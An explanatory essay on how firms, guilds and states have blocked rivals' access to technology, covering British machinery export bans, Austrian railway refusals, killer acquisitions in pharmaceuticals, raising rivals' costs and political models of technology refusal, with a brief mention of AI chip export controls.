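# When technological leaders block rivals: from guilds to export controls and AI

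## What does it mean for a technological leader to block rivals?

A technological leader is a firm, guild or state that can make or do something its rivals cannot yet match. Some leaders sell the technology, license it or teach it to whoever asks, while others block rivals by trying to keep it from spreading. Craft guilds in early modern Europe guarded the methods of their trades. The United States and its allies withheld militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and the United States now restricts the sale to China of chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The few companies and governments that lead in AI face the same choice between blocking and selling.

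In October 1791, The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed a summary of the laws against exporting industrial tools. A customs officer who found wool- or silk-working tools on a ship bound for a foreign port could seize them. The Crown auctioned the tools, and the officer kept half the money. Later acts extended the penalties to machines for cotton, linen, iron and steel, and to models and plans of those machines.

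The other case comes from Austria a few decades later. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, quote the historian Jerome Blum on Emperor Francis I, who rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

The British officers were practising denial, keeping outsiders from getting a technology that Britain had. Any mill in Lancashire could use a spinning machine, but nobody was allowed to take one out of Britain. Francis, in this story, was practising suppression, stopping a technology inside his own territory without affecting railways elsewhere. Denial requires a lead, since nobody can withhold what they do not have, while suppression requires only power over a place or a trade. Austria was well behind Britain in railways when Francis is supposed to have turned them down.

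People confuse the two partly because both are called "blocking technology", and partly because one government can do both at once, even in a single trade. In 1551 England outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, which workers in the finishing trade had fiercely resisted. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, finds that the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century. By then another statute made it an offence to ship tools for finishing woollens abroad, so English law barred clothiers from using one finishing machine at home and from exporting other finishing tools.

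Sometimes a single episode involves both denial and suppression. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. Mokyr reports that the city council, under pressure from the guild of red-metal turners, denied the lathe to other trades by making the inventor promise not to sell it outside the craft. The council then suppressed it by threatening to imprison anyone who sold it.

An observer who sees only that a country lacks railways also cannot tell whether foreigners withheld them or its own rulers refused them. The rulers' reasons may mix the two kinds of fear. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* reports that Qing officials argued that better communications would help foreign armies to expand.

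### Lead, diffusion, rent, tacit knowledge, chokepoint

The size of a lead is the time or money a rival needs to catch up, and it depends on what one counts. The Liverpool–Manchester railway opened in September 1830. Austria's first steam line opened in November 1837, using a locomotive from George Stephenson's English workshop. In October 1844, a locomotive built in Austria, at Wiener Neustadt, pulled the opening train into Graz. These dates come from Klein's 1964 history of Austria's first railways, *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich*. Britain's lead over Austria was thus seven years in running a steam railway and as much as fourteen in building the engines.

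Diffusion is the spread of a technology to people, firms or countries that did not have it. For example, puddling, a method of making wrought iron, reached the Austrian Empire in 1830, when English workmen helped an ironworks at Witkowitz in Moravia light the empire's first puddling furnaces.

A rent is income above what competition would allow, earned from a protected position. When Parliament considered freeing machinery exports in June 1825, the inhabitants of Nottingham petitioned against it. According to the summary in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they emphasised the "immense advantages" that British manufacturers drew from having the machines to themselves. They added that farmers gained too, because prosperous manufacturers paid more for farm produce. Defenders of a rent usually argue that others benefit too, and sometimes this is true.

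Tacit knowledge is skill that passes from person to person by practice and is hard to write down. The Austrian railway could buy its locomotive, but English engine-drivers had to come and train the staff. In eighteenth-century Britain, which lacked reliable technical textbooks, the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. A technology can also come to depend less on tacit knowledge. By 1841 English firms were exporting machine tools for work that had once required a craftsman with a long apprenticeship, so buyers no longer had to hire one.

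A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. For years, the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. A government that can stop ASML's shipments can hold back a chip industry without controlling any chip factory.

### The instruments

A firm can keep a method secret without laws or officials, as some did with eighteenth-century methods of preparing raw wool. But people who know the secret can leave, so governments have also forbidden skilled workers to emigrate, as Britain did in 1719. By 1791, anyone who recruited a textile or metal worker for a foreign country faced a fine of £500 per worker and a year in prison, and a repeat offender faced £1,000 per worker and two years.

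A company with a patent or a design can refuse to license it, so rivals must invent a way around it or go without. It can also buy a rival, along with its engineers, patents and products, and then develop the technology or quietly shelve it. The two outcomes look much alike from outside for some years.

Under export licensing, officials decide shipment by shipment what may leave the country. This is more flexible than a ban because harmless goods can go through, but it works only if officials can tell which goods are harmless. According to Hansard, the Commons heard in February 1825 that British customs officers had testified that they had great difficulty telling prohibited machines from permitted ones. In the same debate, William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, admitted that he had allowed hydraulic presses to be exported on an authority that was "perhaps not strictly legal".

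The last instrument is a rule that makes entry expensive. Mokyr lists licensing, safety regulation, tariffs and control over education and research among the ways defenders of old techniques have used government power to stop new ones. Such rules are the hardest to judge, because we can't infer why a rule was passed from the harm it did to entrants. A safety requirement may protect the public and also benefit an established firm, which can spread the cost of compliance over many more sales than a newcomer can.

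Emigration bans and export licences deny rivals technology, while entry rules mostly keep rivals out of the home market. Secrecy, refusal to license and buyouts can do either. For example, a firm that buys a rival may be keeping the rival's product off its home market or keeping its own methods away from a future competitor.

### What falls outside

Workers who riot against a machine are not leaders blocking rivals, because they fear for their wages, skills and standing and have no technological lead to protect. Farm labourers in the "Captain Swing" riots slowed the spread of steam threshers, but British handloom weavers failed to slow the power loom in the 1820s. The gig mill is a borderline case because workers opposed it and the state banned it. The ban counts as suppression at home, though the people who gained from it had no technological lead.

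A new product may also fail because it costs too much, needs skills that nobody has, or does not fit what people already own. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) gives the example of IBM's operating system OS/2, which Mokyr judges much superior to its competitor MS-DOS but which customers rejected as not compatible enough. Some techniques cannot succeed until many people already use them, so they can disappear without anyone blocking them. OS/2 is a borderline case because whether such a failure counts as blocking depends on where the incompatibility comes from. The owner of a dominant standard does not block rivals merely by profiting from it, but does practise denial by changing the standard, or hiding part of it, so that rival products stop working.

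Patents only partly block rivals. The inventor gets a monopoly for some years but must publish how the invention works, so a patent restricts use while spreading knowledge. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, described an English inventor whose new machine fell under the export ban. The inventor could patent the machine on the Continent but could not ship it there. He could start a factory abroad, or he could sell the patent to a foreigner, hand over the drawings and probably smuggle out a model as well. Selling the patent would let the buyer shut out competitors, but it would also take the design out of Britain.

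A rule that restricts the leader as much as everyone else does not block rivals, even if the leader wrote it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans germ weapons for all its members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is harder to classify. It leaves the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 with their arsenals and forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons, but it also commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament. How far the treaty counts as blocking depends on how much weight that commitment is given.

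### Five questions for every case

Guild ordinances, customs seizures and chip controls have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who held the lead?
2. Whom did the blocker shut out?
3. What did blocking cost the blocker?
4. How long did it last?
5. Did the technology spread anyway?

The third question often has different answers for a country and for the people in it. Babbage, a mathematician who designed calculating machines and knew the engineering trade well, discussed the British ban in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, soon after Parliament had relaxed it. He thought the ban harmed the makers of machinery to benefit the manufacturers who used it. If the harmed industry is the one that produces the next generation of machines, such a policy may erode the country's lead.

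The time until the excluded party could do the thing itself is a better measure of how long blocking lasted than the life of the law. Britain kept some machinery controls until 1843, but Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, a study based on the Board of Trade's papers, finds that the policy had become contradictory and unenforceable long before then. A "yes" to the fifth question does not settle whether blocking failed, because nearly every useful technology spreads eventually. An eight-year delay is a good result for a leader who wanted ten years, but not for one who wanted permanent superiority. The effect of blocking is how much later the technology arrived than it would have without the barrier, which we can only guess at because nobody observed what would have happened without it.

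In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, Francis I of Austria kept steam railways out of his empire to protect his throne. He had no technological lead to defend, since Britain held it, and the people he shut out were his own subjects. The empire lost whatever trade and industry the railways would have brought. His refusal lasted until he died in 1835, and steam trains were running near Vienna two years later.

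### A biased sample

Francis's one-line refusal of a railway is what gets quoted, but the story may be wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Klein records that Austria licensed a horse-drawn railway in September 1824, that its first stretch opened in 1828, and that Francis and the empress rode on it in 1832. The emperor also looked kindly on the plan for the steam line from Vienna, Klein adds, even though he distrusted innovators. The loudest opposition came from carters and innkeepers, and the horse railway suffered from cost overruns and a shortage of trained labour. Acemoglu and Robinson write that the first Austrian railway had to wait for Francis's death, which is true only of steam railways. Klein's account began as an anniversary lecture and is slanted in favour of Austrian engineers. Both versions could be partly right, since Francis may have refused one plan and warmed to another.

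Accounts of Nicholas I of Russia also conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson write that his reign produced a single railway line, under a finance minister who thought trains encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Haywood's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* argues from the history of the St Petersburg–Moscow line that the government, led by the Tsar himself, drove modernisation and that other parts of Russian society did not. In the oldest story of this kind, the emperor Tiberius, who had interests in Roman glassworks, ordered the death of a man who had invented unbreakable glass. Pliny the Elder told a version of it in the first century and already doubted it.

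Failed blocking and refusals by foolish monarchs make more memorable stories than successful blocking, which tends to leave historians little evidence. If a workshop kept its secret until the technique went out of date, there was no smuggling trial, petition to Parliament or famous imitator. Suppression can be just as hard to trace. Cvrcek, in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?*, argues that the revolution of that year changed the Austrian economy mainly through a freer press, better technical education and new associations for sharing knowledge. If so, the earlier censorship and restrictions may have held back more machines than any refusal by Francis, though they left fewer memorable events.

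The surviving records are biased. Jeremy worked from seizure records, official minutes and evidence to parliamentary committees, all of which came from enforcement or complaints. The best-known figures on smuggling come from machine-makers who were campaigning for repeal and had every reason to describe the ban as useless. But smugglers who were never caught kept few records, which makes enforcement look better than it was. No one can calculate how far these errors cancel out, so counting famous cases cannot give a success rate for blocking. Well-documented cases are more useful for showing how a barrier failed, whom it harmed while it stood, and roughly how many years it delayed rivals.

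## When does a company gain more from blocking a rival than from competing?

Historians can seldom measure how much anyone earned by blocking a rival. Economists have instead worked out what a profit-seeking company should do, which depends on what it gains from having a new technique and what it loses if a rival has it instead.

Suppose one company, the incumbent, is the only seller of a product. It earns 100 with the old technique and would earn 130 with a new one. If a newcomer gets the new technique, the two firms compete and prices fall, so the newcomer earns 70 and the incumbent 20. These figures are total profits over the life of the technique, so they can be compared with one-off costs.

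| Who has the new technique | Incumbent earns | Newcomer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Incumbent | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Newcomer | 20 | 70 | 90 |

If no newcomer can enter, the incumbent gains only 30 by innovating, because the new profit of 130 replaces the 100 it already had. An inventor with no existing business who could take over the whole market would gain all 130. Economists call this difference the replacement effect. (Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect applies the idea to rulers, who stand to lose power.)

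In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) showed that a monopolist has less incentive to lower the cost of making an existing product than an outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. If the saving is so large that the old method can no longer compete, the outside inventor collects a full monopoly profit, while the monopolist gains only that profit minus what it was already earning. If the saving is smaller, the outside inventor collects it on every unit the industry sells. The monopolist gains less because it restricts output to keep the price up, so it makes the saving on fewer units.

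The result is less certain for new products. A monopolist can sell the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices, which a newcomer with one product cannot do. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical comparison of monopoly and competition, shows that the monopolist can then have the stronger incentive to innovate.

### What a threatened incumbent will pay

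Arrow's monopolist faced no threat of entry. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled one that did. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares their model to an auction, because the incumbent and a newcomer both spend money on research and whoever spends more is certain to win the patent.

In the example, the incumbent earns 130 if it wins and 20 if it loses, so it will pay up to 110 to win. Only 30 of that 110 comes from having a better technique, and the other 80 is existing profit it would otherwise lose. The newcomer earns 70 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will pay up to 70. If the incumbent spends 71 to win, it is left with 59, much more than the 20 it would earn by losing.

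The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because competition lowers the industry's total profit from 130 to 90. Economists call this the efficiency effect, though what is efficient for the industry's profits is usually bad for its customers. Blocking is worth more to the incumbent than entry is to the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. The incumbent loses this advantage if the new technique makes the old one worthless, because the newcomer would then become the monopolist and each side would bid up to 130.

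Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result tacitly assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, a newcomer who is better at research always wins the race and then strikes a deal with the incumbent. In the example, the newcomer could sell the patent to the incumbent for anything between 70 and 110. The objection undermines the prediction that incumbents will win research races, but customers still face a monopoly afterward. It also suggests that buying a rival is a more natural way to block it than outspending it.

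### Buying a technique and shelving it

So far the new technique has cost nothing to adopt. Now suppose either firm would have to spend 40 on new equipment to use it. An incumbent that owned the technique would be spending 40 to gain 30, so it would not use it and would go on earning 100. It would still pay up to 80 to own the technique, because a newcomer's entry would cut its earnings from 100 to 20. The newcomer could make only 30 from the technique after paying for the equipment, so both firms would gain if the incumbent bought it at any price between 30 and 80.

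The incumbent uses the technique if adoption costs less than 30. It buys the technique and shelves it if adoption costs between 30 and 70. Above 70, the newcomer would not adopt the technique either, so the incumbent has no reason to buy it.

Some companies patent substitutes for their own technologies before potential competitors can. Ceccagnoli found that this practice tended to raise the returns on research markedly for incumbents that had more market power or faced a threat of entry. Research described in Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* suggests that dominant firms often gain more from protecting their position than from bringing inventions to market.

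An unused patent is weak evidence of blocking on its own. If the equipment needed to use an invention costs 40 today but may cost 10 in three years, even a company with no rivals would patent now and wait. *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* shows in a formal model that waiting can be the best choice for a firm that doesn't want to exclude anyone, and that forcing firms to develop their patents would probably discourage research.

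### Drug projects that stopped after a takeover

The pharmaceutical industry offers a better test, because outsiders can follow a drug project from one owner to the next. In one suspicious case, the American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor that was heading for the American market, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, alleged that the purchase had thwarted a challenge to the Acthar monopoly.

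Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, modeled the replacement and efficiency effects together and looked for such purchases among more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer had a drug for the same kind of condition that worked by the same biological mechanism. They compared projects bought by overlapping companies with projects bought by other companies and projects nobody bought.

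Drug projects bought by a company with a competing drug were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects bought by a company without one. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at statistically indistinguishable rates. The drop appeared mainly where the buyer faced few competitors or had many years left on its own patent, as the model predicts, since those buyers had the most profit to protect. Companies were also almost four times as likely to buy a project that overlapped with their own drugs. These overlapping deals clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the FTC, while other deals did not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year.

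A company may also have innocent reasons for stopping a project it has just bought. It might keep only the best of several new projects, but the result held for takeovers of companies with a single drug. It might want the scientists rather than the drug, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive. The overlapping projects also had not been slowing down before the sale.

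*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a critique by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, raises the harder objection that a company already selling a similar drug may recognise a failing project sooner. Such a company could stop more projects early and still bring as many drugs to market. Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping deals just under the notification threshold had much lower launch rates as well as more terminations, which partly answers the objection. But this finding supports their reading of those deals more than of overlapping deals in general.

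*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, looked for killer acquisitions among 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licensing and research agreements as well as takeovers. It could establish what 3,193 of the deals covered, and in 240 of those the parties had potentially competing projects. After 89 of the 240, or just under 3% of the 3,193, one of the competing projects stopped and public records gave no clear technical or safety reason. The study treats these 89 as cases for further scrutiny. It concludes that public information can rarely prove or rule out a killer acquisition, because the evidence of motive is in company files.

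These findings seem strong enough to show that some companies buy rivals in order to shelve their projects, and that such deals are a small minority even in an industry that suits them. How much harm they do is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that without them the industry's rate of developing drug projects would be more than 4% higher, but note that the hope of a buyout may persuade people to start drug companies. *Killing Innovation*, an article on the antitrust response, argues that so many overlapping deals have harmless or beneficial motives that stricter review would raise costs for all of them without stopping the bad ones.

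Later research has not settled the matter, partly because researchers measure different things. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025) lists studies that measure patents, research spending, drugs in clinical trials, newly started projects or approvals by the US drug regulator. A merger could plausibly raise one of these and lower another.

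### When licensing pays better

If the newcomer in the example could also sell in a country where the incumbent has no business, it would earn 50 there. With the new technique, the newcomer would then earn 120 in all and the incumbent 20. Their joint profit would be 140, more than the 130 the incumbent could earn alone.

An incumbent that owns the technique should now license it. It needs a fee of at least 110 to match its profit from keeping the technique to itself, and the newcomer can afford up to 120. At a fee of 115, the incumbent ends up with 135 and the newcomer with 5. A licence that covers only the foreign country would be better still, because the incumbent would keep its 130 at home and the two could share the 50 from abroad. Gilbert notes that a patent holder can license different firms for different territories. The territorial limit is valuable only if the incumbent can enforce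 it, because the joint profit falls back towards 140 if the newcomer's goods reach the home market.

Licensing therefore beats blocking when the rival's entry raises joint profit and the leader can collect enough of the increase. The second condition is often the obstacle because, as Arrow explained, knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay. He can also pass it on to others at almost no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly.

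A patent solves part of this problem by letting the inventor show the invention without losing control of it. If the technique depends on tacit knowledge, the inventor can sell lessons instead, though a licensee may stop paying once it has learned enough. Gilbert cites a 1994 argument by Anton and Yao that the inventor can discourage nonpayment by threatening to teach the licensee's competitors. So a leader with weak patents and easily copied knowledge has a reason to block even when sharing would make both sides richer.

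### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit by making business more expensive for its rivals, even if its own costs rise too. It can do this without owning the technique they need.

Suppose a leader has half the market and many small firms share the rest. A new testing requirement adds 2 to a small firm's cost of making one more unit. The small firms cut back and the market price rises, though by less than 2, because customers buy less. If customers' purchases respond to price half as strongly, in percentage terms, as the small firms' output does, Salop and Scheffman's formula gives a price rise of 1. The leader gains if the requirement adds less than 1 to its own average cost. If it adds 0.40, the leader earns an extra 0.60 per unit. If it adds 1.20, the leader's profit falls, even though the requirement raises the small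 firms' costs more.

A leader gains from a costly rule only if the rule hurts rivals more than the leader, and by enough for the price rise to cover the leader's own extra cost. This is easiest where customers have few alternatives. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals and cost the leader almost nothing. They also cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large firms that relied on machinery.

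A leader that uses a rule to hinder its rivals does not have to lose money first and hope to recover it later, as it would in a price war. It also profits even if the rivals stay in business. Customers normally pay more, but they may still be better off if the rule also improves the product.

How often companies manage this is in dispute. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the FTC, accepted the theory but found its practical uses "extremely limited". They reexamined two well-known cases and concluded that the facts did not meet the theory's requirements.

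### Political connections and slower diffusion

Companies that want favourable rules need political connections. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) combines Italian social security records from 1993 to 2014 with patents, company accounts and the national register of local politicians to identify firms that employed serving politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have such connections and much less likely to innovate. To better isolate the effect of connections, the paper compares firms connected to the winners of close local elections with firms connected to the losers. Connections to the winners increased sales and employment but not productivity.

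The elections help show that connections benefit firms, but not that connected firms used their influence against rivals, since a friendly councillor may simply speed up a permit. A leader may also hire politicians because it has run out of ideas, in which case the connection is a result of its failure to innovate. Still, competition was less healthy in industries with more connected firms, and fewer new firms entered, as one would expect if connections protect incumbents.

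In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates tried to explain why American markets have become more concentrated and why fewer new firms have challenged old ones. They fitted a model of leaders and followers racing in many industries to U.S. data and compared several possible causes. A slowdown in the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers explained the trends best. They also found that patenting had become more concentrated in the firms that already held the most patents, especially after 2000.

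The slowdown in knowledge diffusion is an inference from the model, because nobody observes diffusion directly. Companies might be using patents to block rivals, or new methods might have become harder to copy because they depend on large amounts of data or rare skills. The patent figures lean towards blocking but don't rule out the other explanation.

### Uncertainty, several rivals, and rivals who are customers

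The worked example assumes that the newcomer will certainly get the technique if the incumbent does not. If the chance of that is only 10%, securing the technique is worth 38 to the incumbent instead of 110. In general, its value to the incumbent is 30 plus 80 times that chance, so the incumbent values the technique more than the newcomer does only if the chance is above one half. An incumbent that thinks entry is unlikely may therefore wait until it can no longer block the newcomer cheaply.

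Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when research spending improves the odds of a discovery but does not guarantee it, a monopolist invests less than its challenger in inventions that would make the old technology obsolete. Gilbert adds that the monopolist can invest more than the challenger when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. He found plausible numerical cases in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

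A large enough lead can make blocking unnecessary. Some of the models Gilbert surveys assume that experience accumulates and that success is certain once a firm has spent enough. In those models, a follower that is far behind gives up, so the leader can ignore it. When discovery is uncertain, the follower keeps trying. Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations include cases where the leader eases off and relies on its past research while the follower works harder to catch up.

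Blocking costs much more when there are several rivals. Suppose two newcomers have different techniques, either of which is enough to compete with the incumbent. Each can hold out for 70, because that is what it would earn if the incumbent bought only the other one. Buying both would cost 140, but would protect at most 130 of the incumbent's profit. This fits the finding that drug companies dropped overlapping projects mostly in markets with little competition.

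When a market has several incumbents, each would rather that another paid to keep a newcomer out, since all of them benefit whoever pays. Guild members shared the extra profits from limiting competition, so guilds had to find some way of making every master contribute to protecting those profits.

Finally, a rival may be a customer. Suppose the incumbent would earn 50 selling parts to the newcomer. Entry then leaves the incumbent with 70 instead of 20, so keeping the newcomer out is worth only 60, less than the 70 the newcomer would earn. The incumbent does better to let it in and sell it parts. But a supplier can also use its position to harm a customer. Salop and Scheffman describe a dominant firm that takes over a supplier and raises the price of an input its rivals need, giving up some profit on the input to earn more on the finished product.

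Industries in the same country can also disagree about whether a rival is worth more as a customer, as Britain's machine-makers did with the manufacturers who used their machines.

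## When do governments block a technology at home or deny it to other countries?

A ruler who refuses a useful machine gives up taxes the government could have collected on its earnings, whereas a company that shelves a rival's patent keeps its existing profits. Acemoglu and Robinson explain rulers' refusals by their fear of losing power. They call this the political replacement effect, after Arrow's replacement effect for companies.

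### The ruler's choice

In their model, a ruler lives on taxes and decides whether to allow a new technology that costs nothing to adopt and would raise everyone's output. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and either keep him or bring in a challenger. A challenger who wins always adopts the technology, because he has already taken power and wants the extra revenue. The ousted ruler gets nothing from then on.

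A ruler who blocks a technology gives citizens a reason to replace him, since they know a successor would adopt it. But adopting it may be more dangerous for him. New industries enrich other people, who can use the money to take power. Adoption also makes it harder to predict where the next rebellion will start, so a ruler who has posted his soldiers in the regions that usually rebel must spread them thinly. And a ruler who has survived for years probably suits the country as it is, but may not suit it once it changes.

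Suppose the technology raises output by 20%. A ruler with no advantage over his challengers survives half the time if he adopts it, and each point of advantage adds one percentage point to his chances. If he refuses, each point adds three percentage points, because the technology has not disturbed his advantage. But his chances also fall by 20 percentage points, because a successor could offer the citizens 20% more. His payoff is his chance of surviving multiplied by output, which is 1 without the technology and 1.2 with it.

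| Ruler's advantage | Survives if he adopts | Survives if he refuses | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 points | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 50 points | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Only the ruler in the middle row refuses. The ruler with no advantage adopts because he would probably lose power if he refused, and the ruler with a 50-point advantage adopts because he would keep power either way. With these numbers, a ruler refuses only if his advantage is between about 17 and 33 points. Economists call this relationship non-monotonic because rulers go from adopting to refusing and back to adopting as they become more secure.

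In general, a ruler refuses a technology if *k* > *a* + 1.5(*a* − 1)/*m*, where *a* is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, *m* is the ruler's advantage (0.2 for 20 points), and *k* is the factor by which refusing multiplies that advantage. This holds as long as neither choice makes his survival certain or impossible. For the ruler in the middle row, the right-hand side is 2.7 and *k* is 3, so he refuses. A ruler is therefore most likely to refuse a technology that adds little to output but upsets many political arrangements.

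### Why nobody can buy the ruler off

The ruler in the middle row refuses a 20% rise in output because adopting the technology would leave him 0.06 worse off. The citizens could easily compensate him, and a planner who cared only about output would always adopt. But the ruler needs the compensation after he has lost power, when he can no longer make anyone pay it and his successor has every reason to keep the money. Paying him beforehand would not work either, since he could take the payment and still refuse.

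The ruler also has more to lose if he has income that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson show that he is more likely to refuse new technology when this income is larger, and less likely when workers are better educated, because educated workers gain more from new industry.

A foreign threat can lead a ruler to adopt a technology he would otherwise block. Suppose a hostile power may invade, and the country has a 50% chance of escaping invasion without the technology and 60% with it. The middle ruler's payoff is now 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50, if he adopts and 0.90 × 0.5, or 0.45, if he refuses. He adopts, even though this still raises the risk of an overthrow at home, because an invasion would also remove him from power.

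### Do the historical cases fit?

Acemoglu and Robinson count Britain's landowners among the politically secure elites. The House of Lords protected them, they gave up power slowly through the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and many had money in trade as well as land. They did little to bring about industrialisation but did not resist it.

Before 1848, Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. They dropped their opposition after allying with the industrialists. The German Empire's new constitution gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservative elite to block most laws it disliked. From the 1870s, tariffs also protected the Junkers' produce. These arrangements came about as close as any to compensation that the losers could enforce.

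Russia and Austria-Hungary are the main examples of governments that refused to industrialise. Their monarchs shared little power but feared revolution, and their nobles lived off peasants who owed them labour. Russia began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Industrialisation then brought the unrest the tsars had feared, with a wave of strikes in 1902–1903 and a revolution in 1905. In Japan, the Tokugawa rulers had almost banned overseas trade, but attitudes changed after Britain defeated China in 1842 and an American fleet entered Tokyo Bay in 1853. The government that took over in 1868 stripped the great lords of their power and left much of industry to a few families close to it, so it modernised the country while making itself harder to overthrow.

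The theory fits the cases well, but Acemoglu and Robinson judged how secure each elite was after they knew which countries had industrialised. They acknowledge that researchers still need to measure political competition. Without such a measure, they can count a tsar who appointed every minister as insecure and a British aristocracy that kept conceding the vote to more people as secure, and it is hard to say what evidence would show otherwise. They also read the Crimean defeat both as a foreign threat and as a blow to the tsar's position at home. A weaker position at home leads a ruler to adopt new technology only if he becomes so weak that refusing would end his rule.

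The comparison between Germany and Austria-Hungary has a similar problem. Both had revolutions in 1848, and they differed because of the alliance the Junkers made afterwards, which the model does not explain. The evidence that Francis I and Nicholas I refused railways is also disputed, as Klein's and Haywood's histories show. Japan, and Russia after the Crimean War, are better evidence because in each case the same country changed its policy soon after a foreign shock.

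### Are the blockers afraid of losing money or power?

According to an older view, people whose incomes depend on an old technology block the new one. Simon Kuznets suggested this in 1968, Mancur Olson and Mokyr developed it, and Krusell and Ríos-Rull and then Parente and Prescott turned it into formal models. On this view, a society advances only if it can defeat the groups that would lose money.

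Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group with the power to block a technology, if sure of keeping that power, would do better to allow the technology and take a share of the gains. It would block the technology only if the technology threatened its power. They give the example of Britain's landowners, who accepted industry even though it lowered land values.

The reply assumes that anyone who can stop a machine can also tax the people who use it. A king can do both, but many groups cannot. Nuremberg's metal turners could get the city council to ban sales of the improved lathe, but they could not tax the other trades that would have used it. The prospect of losing money was reason enough for them to block it. The political explanation therefore seems to fit rulers better, and the economic one seems to fit trades and industries that depend on a ruler's help.

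### Which technologies elites block

Frieden and Silve (2021), in *The political reception of innovations*, ask how the technology itself affects the political response to it. They assume an elite that controls taxes and regulation, and they leave aside its fear of losing power. The elite wants tax revenue but also wants to protect the return on its own property. It can take over the innovation, block it, allow it and tax it, or encourage it.

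They identify six features that decide between these, and two of them determine whether the elite's property gains value. An innovation may complement what the elite owns, as fertiliser and mechanical reapers do for landowners, or compete with it, as factories do when they draw labourers off the land and push up farm wages. It may also affect many kinds of property or only a few. An elite has most reason to encourage a technology that complements its property across much of the economy.

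The other four features determine how easily the elite can get at the money:

- **Ease of copying.** An elite can take over only what it can run itself. Frieden and Silve cite a study of Indian ports where Muslim traders were safe among their Hindu partners because nobody could replicate their links with overseas suppliers.
- **Dependence on location.** A mine cannot leave, but an activity that can move to another country limits how heavily its ruler can tax it.
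- **Ease of concealment.** Hidden production escapes both taxes and bans, yet its output still reaches the market and affects prices and wages.
- **Fixed costs.** If entry is expensive, few firms supply the innovation, and weak competition limits what the elite can raise by taxing it.

Railways help show whether elites opposed a technology because they feared revolution or because they would lose income. They raise the value of land, and nobody can hide them or move them abroad, so a landowning elite should have welcomed them on economic grounds alone. If Francis did refuse a steam line, fear of revolution explains it better than any loss of income. Opposition to factories is harder to interpret, because the Junkers had reason to fear both revolution and a loss of income.

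### What a leak costs the leader

A government that denies its technology to foreigners already uses it at home, so the question is how much its lead is worth. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, gave a simple answer for a world where the North invents and the South imitates.

Each year the North invents new goods equal to a fraction *g* of all existing goods. A fraction *t* of the goods that only the North can make leaks to the South each year, and the South takes over their production because its wages are lower. *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) restates the result that the North's share of all goods settles at *g*/(*g* + *t*). The South makes the rest, so the ratio of the number of Northern goods to Southern goods is *g*/*t*. If both rates are 5% a year, each region makes half of all goods.

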